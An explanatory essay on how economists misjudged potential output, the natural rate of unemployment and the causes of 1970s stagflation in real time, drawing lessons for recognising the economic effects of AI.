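# How Economists Misread Structural Change as It Happened, and How Early the Effects of AI Could Be Recognised

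## What does it mean to misread an economic change while it is happening?

In early 1970 the Council of Economic Advisers, a small panel that advises the US president, estimated the lasting growth rate of American productivity at 2.8 percent a year. By early 1979 it had lowered its estimate to 1.5 percent. The revision cut the expected gain in output per hour of work over a decade from 32 percent to 16 percent.

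*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) is the source of the figures, which are estimates that officials and forecasters published at the time. The episode is fairly typical. Economists have often noticed lasting economic changes late or blamed causes that later research revised. The best-documented American cases are the stagflation of the 1970s (high inflation together with high unemployment), the productivity slowdown that overlapped with it, and the spread of computers. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, economists have faced the same problem with artificial intelligence.

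### Lasting changes and passing ones

A structural change is a lasting change in how an economy works, such as a new rate of trend growth or a new mix of jobs. A cyclical change is a temporary movement in output or jobs that fades as demand recovers or cools. The size of a change is a poor guide to which kind it is. US unemployment rose from 3.5 to 14.8 percent between February and April 2020, according to *Understanding Potential GDP and the Output Gap* (2021), a primer from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, but was back under 4 percent within two years. The productivity slowdown lowered yearly growth by only about one and a half percentage points, which is hard to see in any single year, but it lasted until the 1990s.

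To separate the two kinds of change, economists need an estimate of potential output, the output an economy can sustain in normal conditions without rising inflation. As the St. Louis Fed primer explains, this does not mean people working 18-hour days or factories running around the clock. The output gap is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential. If potential output is 100 and actual output is 97, the gap is (97 − 100) ÷ 100, or −3 percent. A negative gap indicates slack, meaning idle workers and machines.

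Nobody can observe potential output, so the 100 in the example is an estimate. If the true figure is 97, there is no gap. Jahan and Mahmud explain in *The Output Gap*, an introduction published by the International Monetary Fund, that every method of estimating potential output splits output into a trend and a cycle and treats the trend as potential. The split is least certain for the most recent months, the ones policymakers care about.

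The natural rate of unemployment, the rate consistent with stable inflation, has the same weakness. If unemployment is 6 percent, there are two points of slack when the natural rate is 4 percent and none when it is 6 percent. Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, found that official US estimates at the start of the 1970s were based on a natural rate of 4 percent, while the Congressional Budget Office later put the rate for those years at about 6 percent.

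### Productivity and technology

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates it with firms that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig a mile a day with an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so the two firms are equally efficient when that cost is included. Carlos has the same workforce and equipment as Bob but digs a mile and a half a day.

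Carlos and Bob differ in total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth left over after accounting for growth in labour and capital. If output grows by 3 percent, and extra hours and machines explain 2 percentage points, TFP growth is 1 percent. Because TFP is a remainder, it measures the size of an improvement but not its cause. Carlos may have better managers, better-trained drivers or a better schedule.

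Trend productivity growth is the lasting part of productivity growth, once short-term swings are removed. An economy whose productivity grows by 4 percent, then 0, then 3, then 1 has a trend of roughly 2, if nothing else is affecting the figures, though something usually is. The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity*, a briefing for members of Congress, describes productivity as highly cyclical, so a reading means little unless you know whether the economy is in a boom or a slump. Edge and colleagues add that the ordinary year-to-year swings are about as large as the shifts in trend of the 1970s and 1990s.

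General-purpose technologies, which are used across most industries, keep improving and prompt further inventions, can change the trend itself. The standard examples are steam power, electricity and computers. In a speech titled *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) judged it increasingly likely that generative AI will join them. Such technologies can take a long time to raise productivity. Brault, Yang and Haghighi (2026) note in *AI Paradox*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, that electricity did not have its full effect on productivity in American factories until the 1920s, roughly forty years after the first central power station opened. They think AI could be quicker because software spreads over the internet at almost no cost.

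AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or assist with, whether or not workers use it. If a job consists of ten equal tasks and AI could help with four, its exposure is 40 percent. Brault and colleagues report a widely cited estimate that around 80 percent of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and about 19 percent have at least half. They caution that exposure does not imply job loss, because AI may make workers more useful instead of replacing them.

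### Noticing a change and explaining it

Detection means establishing that something lasting has changed, while attribution means establishing what caused it. Economists can detect a change without being able to attribute it. They have long agreed that American productivity growth slowed after 1973, yet the Congressional Research Service, writing after the boom of the late 1990s, still described the slowdown as "poorly understood".

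Evidence on AI is at an earlier stage. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study, Kaymak (2026) found that since late 2022 US unemployment has risen more in occupations with greater AI exposure, especially among young workers. This pattern is worth detecting, but it will take time to learn whether it lasts. To attribute it to AI, an economist would also have to rule out other causes that have affected the same occupations since 2022.

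If we separate detection from attribution, we can distinguish four kinds of error. Economists can recognise a change late, see it but misjudge its size, name the wrong cause, or raise a false alarm by announcing a lasting change that has not taken place.

Economists who recognise a change late often misjudge its size as well. They now date the productivity revival of the 1990s to the middle of that decade. In the estimates that Edge and colleagues gathered, the Congressional Budget Office put trend productivity growth at 1.3 percent in early 1995 and at only 1.5 percent by early 1998. It then raised its estimate to 2.3 percent in 2000 and 2.7 percent in 2001, before cutting it to 2.2 percent a year later, after a recession. The office was therefore several years late in recognising the revival and then, by its own later estimate, overstated trend growth by half a percentage point.

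Economists are more likely to credit a change to the wrong cause when a fashionable explanation is available. US productivity has grown unusually fast in the 2020s, and anyone looking for an effect of AI might credit AI without considering other causes. Barr traced the start of the faster growth to a surge of new businesses and to the pandemic and the labour shortage that followed, which pushed firms to invest in labour-saving equipment. He thought AI may have contributed more recently, but that generative AI had not yet spread far enough to explain much. If Barr is right, an economist who credited AI with the whole improvement would have detected a real change but misattributed most of it.

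The clearest false alarm in this literature came in 1970, when US officials raised their projection for the growth of potential output from 4 to 4.3 percent a year because they believed it had sped up in the late 1960s. By the later estimates that Orphanides used, growth had already begun to slow.

Reducing one of these errors tends to make another worse. Someone who waits for ten years of data before announcing a new trend will raise few false alarms but will always announce real trends late.

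### How anyone can tell that a judgement was wrong

To judge a past assessment of the economy fairly, one needs the figures its author had. Real-time data are the figures as they stood on a given date, before later revisions, and a data vintage is one dated version of a statistical series. Revisions can be small. *ALFRED*, the St. Louis Fed's online archive of vintages, gives the example of US unemployment in January 1990, which was first published as 5.3 percent that February and revised to 5.4 percent in March 1996. Revisions can also change whether the data show a gain in jobs. According to the FRED Blog, which the same bank runs, the figures for January 2008 showed no monthly gain in US employment until the February 2011 vintage.

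Historians of economic policy then compare what people said at the time, and the data they had, with the later consensus, which is the view most specialists hold after decades of revised data and research. Taking account of the data available at the time can change the verdict. In the 1990s the economist John Taylor proposed a formula for setting the central bank's interest rate, which rises by one and a half points for each extra point of inflation and by half a point for each extra point of the output gap. Taylor applied it to the 1970s using revised data, found that the Federal Reserve had kept rates far below what the formula required, and concluded that following it would have steered policy away from the decade's inflation. Orphanides repeated the exercise for every quarter from late 1968 to late 1979, using only figures publicly available at the time. The formula now gave rates close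 to those the Federal Reserve had actually set, so following it would have led to much the same mistake.

The phrase "economists believed" usually covers a range of views, so it matters whose view a historian treats as the view of the time. In early 1999, for example, the Congressional Budget Office put trend productivity growth at 1.8 percent, while the Council of Economic Advisers put the same measure at 1.3 percent.

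The later consensus also changes. In 2016 Edge and another Federal Reserve economist, Jeremy Rudd, concluded that the central bank's real-time estimates of the output gap had become much more reliable since the mid-1990s. They compared those estimates with ones made about two years after each period ended. Quast and Wolters (2023), in *The Federal Reserve's Output Gap*, repeated the test using estimates from December 2016, and most of the improvement disappeared. Revisions to the estimates for 1994 to 2006 now varied 93 percent as much as the gap itself, up from about half as much in the earlier comparison. The staff had still stopped overstating slack, which they had done by more than two points on average between 1980 and 1992.

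Quast and Wolters found that the largest revisions came after recessions, when economists rethink their models, and that some reached back two decades. They suggest grading each estimate against the first vintage after the next recession that brings a substantial revision. This rule is sensible but slow, since an estimate of the output gap for 2026 could not be graded until after a recession that has yet to happen.

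Hindsight also distorts the comparison by making signals look clearer than they were at the time. Suppose productivity grows by 3 percent a year for three years and then by 1 percent. The fourth figure may reflect a bad year or the start of a new trend, and the four numbers alone are not enough to tell which. Somebody who also has the next five years of data can see when the trend changed, so the signal in year four looks obvious. Recognising a change late is therefore a serious error only if the evidence available at the time could have supported recognising it earlier.

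### Why the distinction matters for decisions

When output falls short of potential because people and firms are spending too little, the standard remedy is to raise demand by cutting interest rates, increasing government spending or cutting taxes. In an economy with actual output of 97 and potential output of 100, this puts idle people and machines back to work. If potential output has also fallen to 97, the same stimulus mostly pushes up prices. Orphanides and Williams (2003), in *The Decline of Activist Stabilization Policy*, blame a similar misjudgement, of the natural rate, for a run of policy errors that destabilised the American economy in the 1970s. If officials instead mistake a slump for a structural change and hold back, people whom more spending would have employed stay out of work.

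Central bankers now worry about misreading the effects of AI. Barr told business economists in February 2026 that monetary policy can treat a downturn but cannot change the structural forces that set long-run employment, and that policymakers could find it hard to tell the two apart in real time. A week later Cook (2026), another Federal Reserve governor, warned in *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel* that in a productivity boom unemployment could rise without any increase in slack, so lower interest rates might not help the unemployed without also adding to inflation. The Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, has set up a task force on AI, jobs and interest rates, but it had not settled how widely AI will change employment by November, according to a news report that month, EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026).

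Brault and colleagues at the Bank of Canada say it is crucial to get better at telling structural from cyclical weakness while it is happening. As workers move from shrinking industries to growing ones, wages and prices rise where labour is short but fall very little where it is plentiful, so inflation and unemployment can rise together. They warn that if a central bank fought this inflation hard, it could slow the movement of workers and prolong the unemployment.

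Brault and colleagues suggest several signs to watch, and two of them already give conflicting results for AI. Unemployment that rises mainly in particular occupations suggests structural change, and Kaymak found roughly that pattern in occupations exposed to AI. Structural change should also raise the rate at which workers in exposed industries leave or lose their jobs. But Kaymak found that workers in exposed occupations were not losing jobs any faster. They were taking longer to find new ones, which on the Bank of Canada's list looks more like an ordinary slowdown. The job-loss sign is probably the weaker of the two, because a structural change would cause no job losses if firms responded to AI by hiring fewer beginners and keeping their existing staff.

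## How far did officials of the 1970s misjudge what the economy could produce?

From late 1968 to the end of 1976, the US Commerce Department published the Council of Economic Advisers' estimate of potential output beside actual output in a monthly bulletin, *Business Conditions Digest*. Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, used old issues to reconstruct the output gap, the difference between the two, as readers would have seen it in each quarter from the end of 1968.

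The figures came out a quarter late, so he paired each quarter with the previous quarter's gap. He found no Commerce Department series for 1977 to 1979, so he combined the Council's annual estimates of potential output with the first published figures for actual output. He then compared the results with the figures available in October 1999, using the Congressional Budget Office's later estimates of potential output.

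In 1969 officials' real-time estimate of the output gap overstated the economy's idle capacity by about 2 percentage points. The error grew through the early 1970s, passed 10 points in 1975 and shrank towards the end of the decade.

### Where the error came from

The estimate of the output gap in 1975 was wrong because the figures for both actual and potential output were wrong.

Government statisticians had underestimated what the economy was producing. The figures available in early 1975 showed output growing three points less over the previous three years than the 1999 figures do. Few of the quarterly errors in growth were remarkable by themselves, but they added up in the level of output. Orphanides calculates that these underestimates account for as much as five points of the error in the output gap in 1975, the worst year.

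The rest of the error came from overestimating the growth of potential output. The Council's 1970 estimate of 4.3 percent a year was reasonable given the previous two decades, when output had grown by an average of 4.2 percent. But from 1970 to 1998 output grew by only 2.8 percent a year. The Council went back to 4 percent in 1974, then cut the figure to 3.75 in 1976, 3.5 in 1977 and 3 in 1979, each time lagging behind a slowdown that had started in the late 1960s. Such errors compound. If potential output grows by 3 percent a year and an official assumes 4.3 percent, the official's estimate will be 1.3 percent too high after one year and about 6.5 percent too high after five.

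Officials also began the decade assuming a natural rate of unemployment of 4 percent. The assumption went back to mid-1955, when unemployment was near 4 percent and prices were stable, and the Council took the economy to have been at its potential. A rule of thumb devised by the economist Arthur Okun translates errors in the natural rate into errors in the output gap. In the 1970s economists used it in roughly this form:

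output gap = −3 × (unemployment rate − natural rate)

If unemployment is 6 percent and the natural rate is 4 percent, the output gap is −6 percent. If the natural rate is also 6 percent, the gap is zero. A 2-point error in the natural rate therefore causes a 6-point error in the gap.

That figure is only a rough guide. In 1969, when officials were already assuming 4 percent, the measured error in the gap was about 2 points, and economists now usually multiply by 2 or 2.5 instead of 3. The later estimate of about 6 percent for the natural rate is also uncertain. *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates* (Orphanides and Williams, 2002) compares eleven retrospective estimates for 1970, which range from 4.2 to 6.5 percent with a median of 5. If the median is right, officials were wrong by one point instead of two.

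The errors in potential growth and in the natural rate also overlap, since both led officials to overstate potential output. Adding them together would count part of the mistake twice.

### What the errors did to interest rates

John Taylor's formula for the central bank's interest rate shows how a mistaken gap can turn into mistaken policy. Written out, the Taylor rule is:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

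The first 2 is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that Taylor assumed would keep the economy steady. The 2 inside the brackets is the inflation target. If inflation is 6 percent and the true output gap is zero, the rule gives 2 + 6 + 2 + 0, or 10 percent. An official who believes the gap is −2 gets 9 percent, and one who believes it is −10 gets 5 percent. Gap errors of the size seen in 1969 and 1975 therefore lower the prescribed rate by 1 and 5 percentage points. In the second case the rate is below inflation, so borrowers repay less in purchasing power than they borrowed.

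First estimates of inflation were also more than a percentage point too low in the two years before prices rose sharply in 1974, which lowers the interest rate the rule prescribes by at least another 1.5 points.

These errors explain why the rule closely matched the Federal Reserve's actual decisions when Orphanides applied it to real-time figures. It even reproduced the large cuts around the recessions of 1970 and 1974 and the increases that followed.

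The formula also gives a rough idea of how much inflation a lasting error can cause. Once inflation and interest rates have settled, the last two terms of the rule must cancel out, so inflation must exceed 2 percent by the size of the negative gap officials perceive. If they persistently see a gap of −6 when the true gap is zero, inflation settles at 8 percent.

A formula can match actual interest rates even if officials were not thinking about the gap, so the record of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the Federal Reserve's interest rate, is better evidence. In August 1970 the economy had stopped shrinking and inflation was still above 4 percent. The committee split six to six over whether to ease policy further. One governor argued for easing because staff forecasts implied a gap of 5.5 to 6 percent by the following spring, which he did not consider a satisfactory policy goal.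 The committee eased, with three members dissenting. The output forecasts were quite accurate, but the estimate of potential output he compared them with was far too high.

Two leading officials later acknowledged the mistake. Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1970 to 1978, pointed to the rise in the natural rate of unemployment and the slowdown in productivity. Herbert Stein, a member and later chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers under President Nixon, called the belief in a 4 percent natural rate "the most serious error of the Nixon CEA". He and his colleagues had thought unemployment slightly above 4 percent would be enough to hold down inflation.

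### A weak response to inflation, or too much faith in the gap?

Taylor and, separately, the economists Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler argued instead that the Federal Reserve reacted too weakly to inflation. When inflation rises by one point, a central bank has to raise its interest rate by more than one point, or borrowing becomes cheaper, adjusted for inflation, and demand grows further. Using revised data, Clarida, Galí and Gertler estimated that before Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979 the Federal Reserve raised its rate by only 0.75 to 0.80 points for each point of expected inflation.

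Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, estimated the same kind of equation from the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff had given policymakers at the time. The estimated response to inflation rose only slightly, from 1.64 points before Volcker to 1.80 afterwards, while the response to the output gap fell by about half, from 0.57 to 0.27.

The two sets of figures give such different answers because the relationship between the output gap and expected inflation differs between them. In the staff's real-time figures, high expected inflation tended to coincide with a large perceived shortfall in output. The inflation was a reason to raise interest rates and the shortfall a reason to cut them, so the Federal Reserve raised them less than inflation alone would have suggested. In the revised figures most of the shortfall is gone, and the gap has almost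 no correlation with expected inflation. To an economist using those figures, the Federal Reserve appears to have tolerated inflation for no reason. When Orphanides left the gap out of his equation, the estimated response to inflation fell from 1.64 to 0.94.

He used the estimates to work out how much inflation the misjudged gap had caused. He divided the Federal Reserve's response to the gap (0.57) by the amount by which its response to inflation exceeded 1 (0.64), which gives about 0.9 points of extra inflation for each point of lasting error. The error averaged 4.9 points up to mid-1979, which implies about 4.4 points of extra inflation, so a Federal Reserve aiming at 2 percent would have ended up with more than 6. Under the policy it followed after 1979, the same error would have added about 1.7 points.

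I would not rely heavily on the 4.4. The estimate of 1.64 has a standard error of 0.38, so it is less than two standard errors above 1, the value that separates the two explanations. The calculation divides by the estimate's distance from 1, so a modest change in the estimate would change the result a great deal. The fall in the response to the gap is better established, since Orphanides found it statistically significant at every forecast horizon he tried.

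### Did better estimates exist at the time?

The reconstruction holds only if policymakers believed the official gap. Taylor objected that the Council's estimates had been politicised since the late 1960s and that serious analysts, including Burns, ignored them. In *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation*, Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009) followed up the objection by asking what natural rate an official could have found in the economic research of the time.

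They found that researchers had moved away from 4 percent early. A task force report that Burns himself sent to Nixon in January 1969 put normal unemployment at between 4 and 5 percent. In 1970 George Perry argued that the unemployment rate consistent with any given rate of inflation had risen because teenagers and women, who then had higher unemployment rates than adult men, made up a growing share of workers. Two papers by Robert Gordon, from 1971 and 1972, imply a natural rate of about 5.2 percent on average, and four studies published between 1974 and 1977 put it at around 5.5 percent. The Council raised its official figure to 4.9 percent only in 1977, and in the same report its staff wrote that the true rate was perhaps closer to 5.5 percent.

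Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell put these figures into Okun's rule. Unemployment peaked at 6.0 percent in late 1971, which with a natural rate of 5.2 percent gives an output gap of −3 × 0.8, or −2.4 percent. In spring 1975 unemployment peaked at 8.9 percent, which with a natural rate of 5.5 percent gives a gap of −10.2 percent. The table compares these gaps with the official ones, with later estimates, and with those from a simple method already in use in the 1970s, which measured how far output was from a straight-line trend.

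| Estimate of the output gap, in percent | Late 1971 | Spring 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Official figure at the time | −6.7 | −16.2 |
| Okun's rule with natural rates from research of the 1970s | −2.4 | −10.2 |
| Distance from a straight-line trend, using real-time data | −2.2 | −10.8 |
| Congressional Budget Office, later estimate | −1.3 | −5.0 |

On these figures, using the research would have removed about four-fifths of the official error in 1971 and a little over half of it in 1975. In 1975 it would also have raised the Taylor rule's interest rate by 3 percentage points. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell conclude that the Federal Reserve kept rates below what the rule required after both recessions.

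Better estimates of the natural rate existed, but it is less clear that an official could have been confident in them. Of the four studies behind the figure of 5.5 percent for 1975, two appeared only in 1976 or later. Estimates from the start of the decade also varied widely. Robert Hall, for example, wrote in 1970 that most economists put the rate between 4 and 5 percent. Using the midpoint, 4.5 percent, gives a gap of −4.5 for late 1971 and removes about half of the improvement. Estimates of potential output gave even less warning. Peter Clark, whose work led to the Council's large revision of 1977, wrote in 1979 that researchers from 1964 to 1974 had disagreed about methods but hardly at all about the results, which were similar to the Council's or somewhat higher.

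The Federal Reserve also seems to have stopped accepting the official gap. During 1976 it kept its interest rate about 2 points above the level the Taylor rule gives with official figures. The rule would have given that higher rate with a gap 4 points smaller, and in January 1977 the Council cut its estimate of potential output for 1976 by 4 points. In *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation*, Orphanides (2002) repeated his analysis with unemployment in place of output. He found that the Federal Reserve's decisions were consistent with a perceived natural rate of unemployment of 5.1 percent if it was aiming at 2 percent inflation. He wrote that he could not reconstruct how policymakers' shared view of the natural rate changed over the period.

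A natural rate of unemployment of 5.1 percent is close to the figure Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell took from the research for 1971 and 1972, so the two sides disagree less than the argument over official figures suggests. The Federal Reserve probably did underestimate the natural rate, but by about one percentage point for much of the decade rather than the two points that the official 4 percent implies.

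Even the best research of the day would have left a large error in 1975. Using later figures, a natural rate of 6.2 percent and a multiplier of 2 in Okun's rule, Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell put the output gap that spring at −5.4 percent instead of −10.2 percent. By my arithmetic, a little under half of the difference comes from the natural rate and the rest from the multiplier. They attribute the remaining error in the natural rate to the productivity slowdown, which economists had not yet recognised.

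The two sides also disagree about forecasts. Using straight-line gaps and actual inflation over the previous year, Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell estimated that the Federal Reserve raised its rate by 0.95 points for each point of inflation between 1969 and 1979. The estimate rises to 1.32 if the staff's inflation forecasts for the next quarter replace actual inflation, because the staff kept predicting that recessions would bring inflation down faster than they did. Orphanides found that the staff's inflation forecasts for the year ahead were about one point too low on average. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell argue that a central bank cannot claim to have fought inflation by reacting firmly to forecasts that were regularly too optimistic.

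That is fair as a judgement of the results, but it does not show that officials were indifferent to inflation. Someone who believes the economy has a lot of slack will also expect inflation to fall, so officials' inflation forecasts and their estimates of the output gap were probably wrong for the same reason. Both sides accept that the Federal Reserve cut interest rates too far in response to perceived slack. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell estimate that it cut them by 0.7 points for each point of the gap, compared with 0.5 in Taylor's rule, a difference of 2 points when the gap is −10.

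### Setting interest rates without the gap

If nobody can measure the gap reliably, one solution is to leave it out. Orphanides and Williams proposed a rule that uses only published figures:

new interest rate = last quarter's rate + a × (inflation − target) − b × (change in unemployment)

In their main model of the US economy, the best values are about 0.35 for a and 6 for b. Suppose the inflation target is 2 percent, inflation is 4 percent and unemployment has just risen from 5.0 to 5.1 percent. The excess inflation adds 0.7 points to the interest rate and the rise in unemployment subtracts 0.6, so the central bank raises its rate by 0.1 points. The result is the same whether the natural rate of unemployment is 4 or 6 percent.

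They tested the rule on a stylised version of the 1970s, in which the natural rate of unemployment rises by 1.5 points over two and a half years and officials learn of it slowly. The natural rate of interest, the inflation-adjusted rate that keeps the economy steady, rises by the same amount. Under the Taylor rule, inflation peaks 3 points above target. Under a more elaborate rule, designed to be ideal for officials who know both natural rates exactly, inflation peaks nearly 7 points above target and is still almost 3 points too high after seven years. The rule without the gap does not prevent the first rise in inflation, but it brings inflation back towards the target much sooner, because the central bank does not try to push unemployment down to a level the economy cannot sustain.

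A rule that leaves out the gap performs somewhat worse than one that uses it if estimates of the gap are good. Orphanides and Williams score each rule by how much inflation, unemployment and interest rates fluctuate under it, and lower is better. In their main model, the rule without the gap scores 1.46. The rule that would be best if officials had perfect knowledge scores 1.23 when they do, 4.71 when their errors are of the usual historical size, and 15.16 when the errors are twice as large. Officials therefore do much more harm by underestimating their errors than by overestimating them.

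This result depends on people being forward-looking. In a second model, where people expect future inflation to resemble past inflation, the rule without the gap scores 5.13 with errors of the usual size, worse than the ideal rule's 2.53. In this model, it beats the ideal rule only when the errors are about three times as large. But in every model that Orphanides and Williams tried, the best response to the gap became smaller as the natural rates became harder to measure. That supports giving the gap less weight more strongly than it supports ignoring it.

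Jonathan Parker, who discussed the paper when it was presented, thought the models were too similar to settle the matter. He also thought economists should be able to estimate the natural rate better. A method developed by Robert Shimer adjusts for the age of the workforce, and Parker showed that its estimates using only the data available at the time hardly differed from those made with hindsight. This fits the research of the 1970s, when economists who studied the make-up of the workforce were among the first to abandon the 4 percent figure.

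In 2003, Orphanides and Williams simulated the economy from 1966 onward with a model in which people learn from experience what inflation to expect. When the simulated officials knew the true natural rate of unemployment, inflation in the 1970s stayed between about 2 and 4 percent. It was similarly stable when they misjudged the natural rate as the real officials had, but did not react to the unemployment gap. The simulations assume that the later estimate of about 6 percent is correct, so the benefits would presumably be smaller if the natural rate was nearer 5 percent.

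The 1990s provide a partial test, because the natural rate of unemployment then seems to have fallen rather than risen. Orphanides and Williams noted in 2002 that Federal Reserve staff and some members of its rate-setting committee put the rate at around 6 percent in 1994 and 1995. By 2000 one governor thought 5 to 5.25 percent more likely. If policymakers had relied on the earlier estimate as officials did in the 1970s, they would have kept interest rates too high and might have caused prices to fall. Instead, inflation stayed close to what they wanted. Orphanides and Williams suggest that the Federal Reserve had come to rely less on the gap, while Laurence Ball and Robert Tchaidze argue that it lowered its estimate of the natural rate quickly in the second half of the decade.

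## What did economists of the 1970s blame for stagflation, and what is blamed now?

Officials who believed the economy had a lot of slack had to explain why prices kept rising anyway. Most decided that demand had little to do with it and blamed unions, large companies, bad harvests and oil producers. Economists now put much more of the blame on the central bank, though they still argue about how much the oil shocks mattered.

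### A trade-off that did not last

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that for almost a century British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for the United States. They roughly estimated that stable prices would require unemployment of 5 to 6 percent, while unemployment of 3 percent would come with inflation of 4 to 5 percent a year. They warned that the curve could shift, but many readers treated it as a fixed set of choices between inflation and unemployment.

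On such a menu, a recession should bring inflation down. US inflation instead rose, from an average of 2.6 percent a year in the long expansion of the 1960s to 4.9 percent in the recession of 1970, and from 5.2 percent in the recovery to 9.6 percent in the recession of 1973 to 1975 (Barsky and Kilian, 2002, *Do We Really Know that Oil Caused the Great Stagflation?*).

Edmund Phelps in 1967 and Milton Friedman in a lecture published in 1968 had warned that the trade-off would not last. Workers and firms agree wages and prices with an eye to the inflation they expect, so inflation lowers unemployment only while it takes them by surprise. A simple version of the idea is:

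inflation = expected inflation − 0.5 × (unemployment rate − natural rate)

Suppose, for illustration, that the natural rate of unemployment is 5 percent and that people expect last year's inflation to continue. Each point of unemployment below the natural rate raises inflation by 0.5 points a year, and each point above lowers it by the same amount. If prices are stable at first and the government holds unemployment at 4 percent, inflation is 0.5 percent in the first year, 1 percent in the second and 6 percent by the twelfth. If unemployment then rises to 6 percent, inflation is still 5.5 percent the next year. Friedman guessed that the first effects of a surprise inflation would last two to five years.

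John Taylor and Thomas Sargent have argued that officials caused the inflation of the 1970s by trying to exploit the old trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Nelson (2004), in *The Great Inflation of the Seventies*, disagrees. He searched 22 American and 12 British newspapers for what policymakers and commentators said at the time, and found little sign that policymakers thought they were accepting higher inflation in return for more jobs. From 1970 the leading American officials adopted a theory that demand hardly affected inflation unless the economy was running above its potential.

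### Unions, companies and the controls of 1971

According to the theory of cost-push inflation, prices rise because unions force up wages or companies raise their margins, and they keep rising even when demand is weak. In December 1969 Sylvia Porter, whose financial column ran in 350 newspapers, told readers that this kind of inflation was replacing the familiar kind, in which excess demand pulls prices up.

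In May 1970 Arthur Burns, the new chairman of the Federal Reserve, wanted government guidance on wages and prices only as a supplement to restraint on demand. By December, in his speech *The Basis for Lasting Prosperity*, Burns (1970) said the inflation was "no longer due to excess demand" and came mainly from rising wages. His evidence was that hourly pay had risen by about 7 percent that year, roughly as fast as the year before, and that new union contracts were becoming more generous although unemployment had gone up. He also complained of the excessive power of some corporations, in a passage that Uneasy Money's *Arthur Burns and How Things Fell Apart in the 1970s* (2019) reprints.

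Burns had also noticed that output per hour stopped growing between mid-1968 and early 1970, which was the beginning of the productivity slowdown. He blamed lax management during the boom, and took the recovery over the next two quarters as proof that firms had reformed.

He argued that inflation was cost-push because prices were still rising while the economy had slack, so something other than demand must be pushing them up. That argument fails if there was no slack, and the later estimates that Nelson cites show almost none in the first half of 1971.

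Nelson's most useful point is that each error made the other harder to detect. The economist Lars Svensson had objected that officials could not have believed in so much slack for so long, because they would have realised from high inflation that they were wrong. His objection applies only to officials who thought inflation reflected demand. Those who blamed unions could see inflation rise without doubting their estimates of slack.

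President Nixon's team was also pushing Burns for lower interest rates in the same weeks as the Los Angeles speech, according to Hughes in *Rethinking Arthur Burns, the Worst Fed Chair in History*. But the theory was not simply a favour to the White House, which opposed formal controls until August 1971. By then unemployment was stuck at 6 percent and, according to the magazine Financial History (2021), longshoremen, steelworkers and railroad workers had gone on strike. Nixon took his advisers to Camp David for a weekend and told them he would freeze wages, prices and rents.

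If a central bank is already restraining demand but nobody believes it will persist, a temporary wage and price freeze can lower inflation expectations sooner and spare some unemployment. Samuelson warned in 1968 that wage and price guidelines would be ruined if they were used in place of sound demand policy. The government did roughly what he had warned against, holding prices down by order while it stimulated demand to restore full employment. M2, a broad measure of the money supply, grew by 3.9 percent in 1970, 12.1 percent in 1971 and 12.4 percent in 1972.

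The policy seemed to work at first. Consumer price inflation fell to 3.3 percent in 1972, and Nixon spoke of 2.5 percent by the end of 1973. Even Friedman wrote in October 1972 that money growth, though higher than he liked, had not been dangerously high. But inflation rose to 6.3 percent in 1973 and 11 percent in 1974.

### Food, oil and bad luck

In September 1973 Burns blamed the new inflation on crop failures, environmental regulation, the fall of the dollar, shortages of basic materials and rising fuel prices. He conceded that boom conditions had played some part, but denied that a tighter monetary policy would have made much difference. He published this a month before the Arab–Israeli war, after which OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, quadrupled oil prices.

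The economist Alan Blinder gave the supply-shock explanation its best-known form in 1979. As Barsky and Kilian summarise him, the inflation of 1973 and 1974 came from higher food and oil prices and the end of price controls, and was not a monetary phenomenon. For example, if fuel takes 5 percent of household spending and its price doubles, the overall price level rises by 5 percent. Inflation is 5 points higher for a year, then returns to its earlier rate even if fuel stays expensive.

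A single shock therefore explains a spike in inflation better than a decade of it. Officials blamed wages for the rest. John Dunlop, who ran the agency in charge of the controls, feared in 1974 that cost-of-living clauses would make temporary price rises permanent. But in March 1975 Walter Heller, a former chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, observed that the expected wage explosion was not happening. Nelson attributes this to slower money growth in 1973 and 1974. Heller's observation fits Blinder's account equally well, because inflation also falls when one-off shocks fade.

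In 1977 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises the governments of rich countries, published a report by a group of independent experts led by Paul McCracken, Nixon's first chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers. The causes they listed were rising wage aspirations after two decades of prosperity, simultaneous booms across countries in 1972 and 1973, commodity speculation, oil, and the collapse of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates. They admitted that governments had made avoidable mistakes, but gave most weight to an "unusual bunching of unfortunate disturbances", which they thought unlikely to recur on the same scale. The economist Lawrence Klein, in his conference paper *Disturbances to the International Economy*, similarly described a run of world-scale shocks that had started with Nixon's measures of August 1971.

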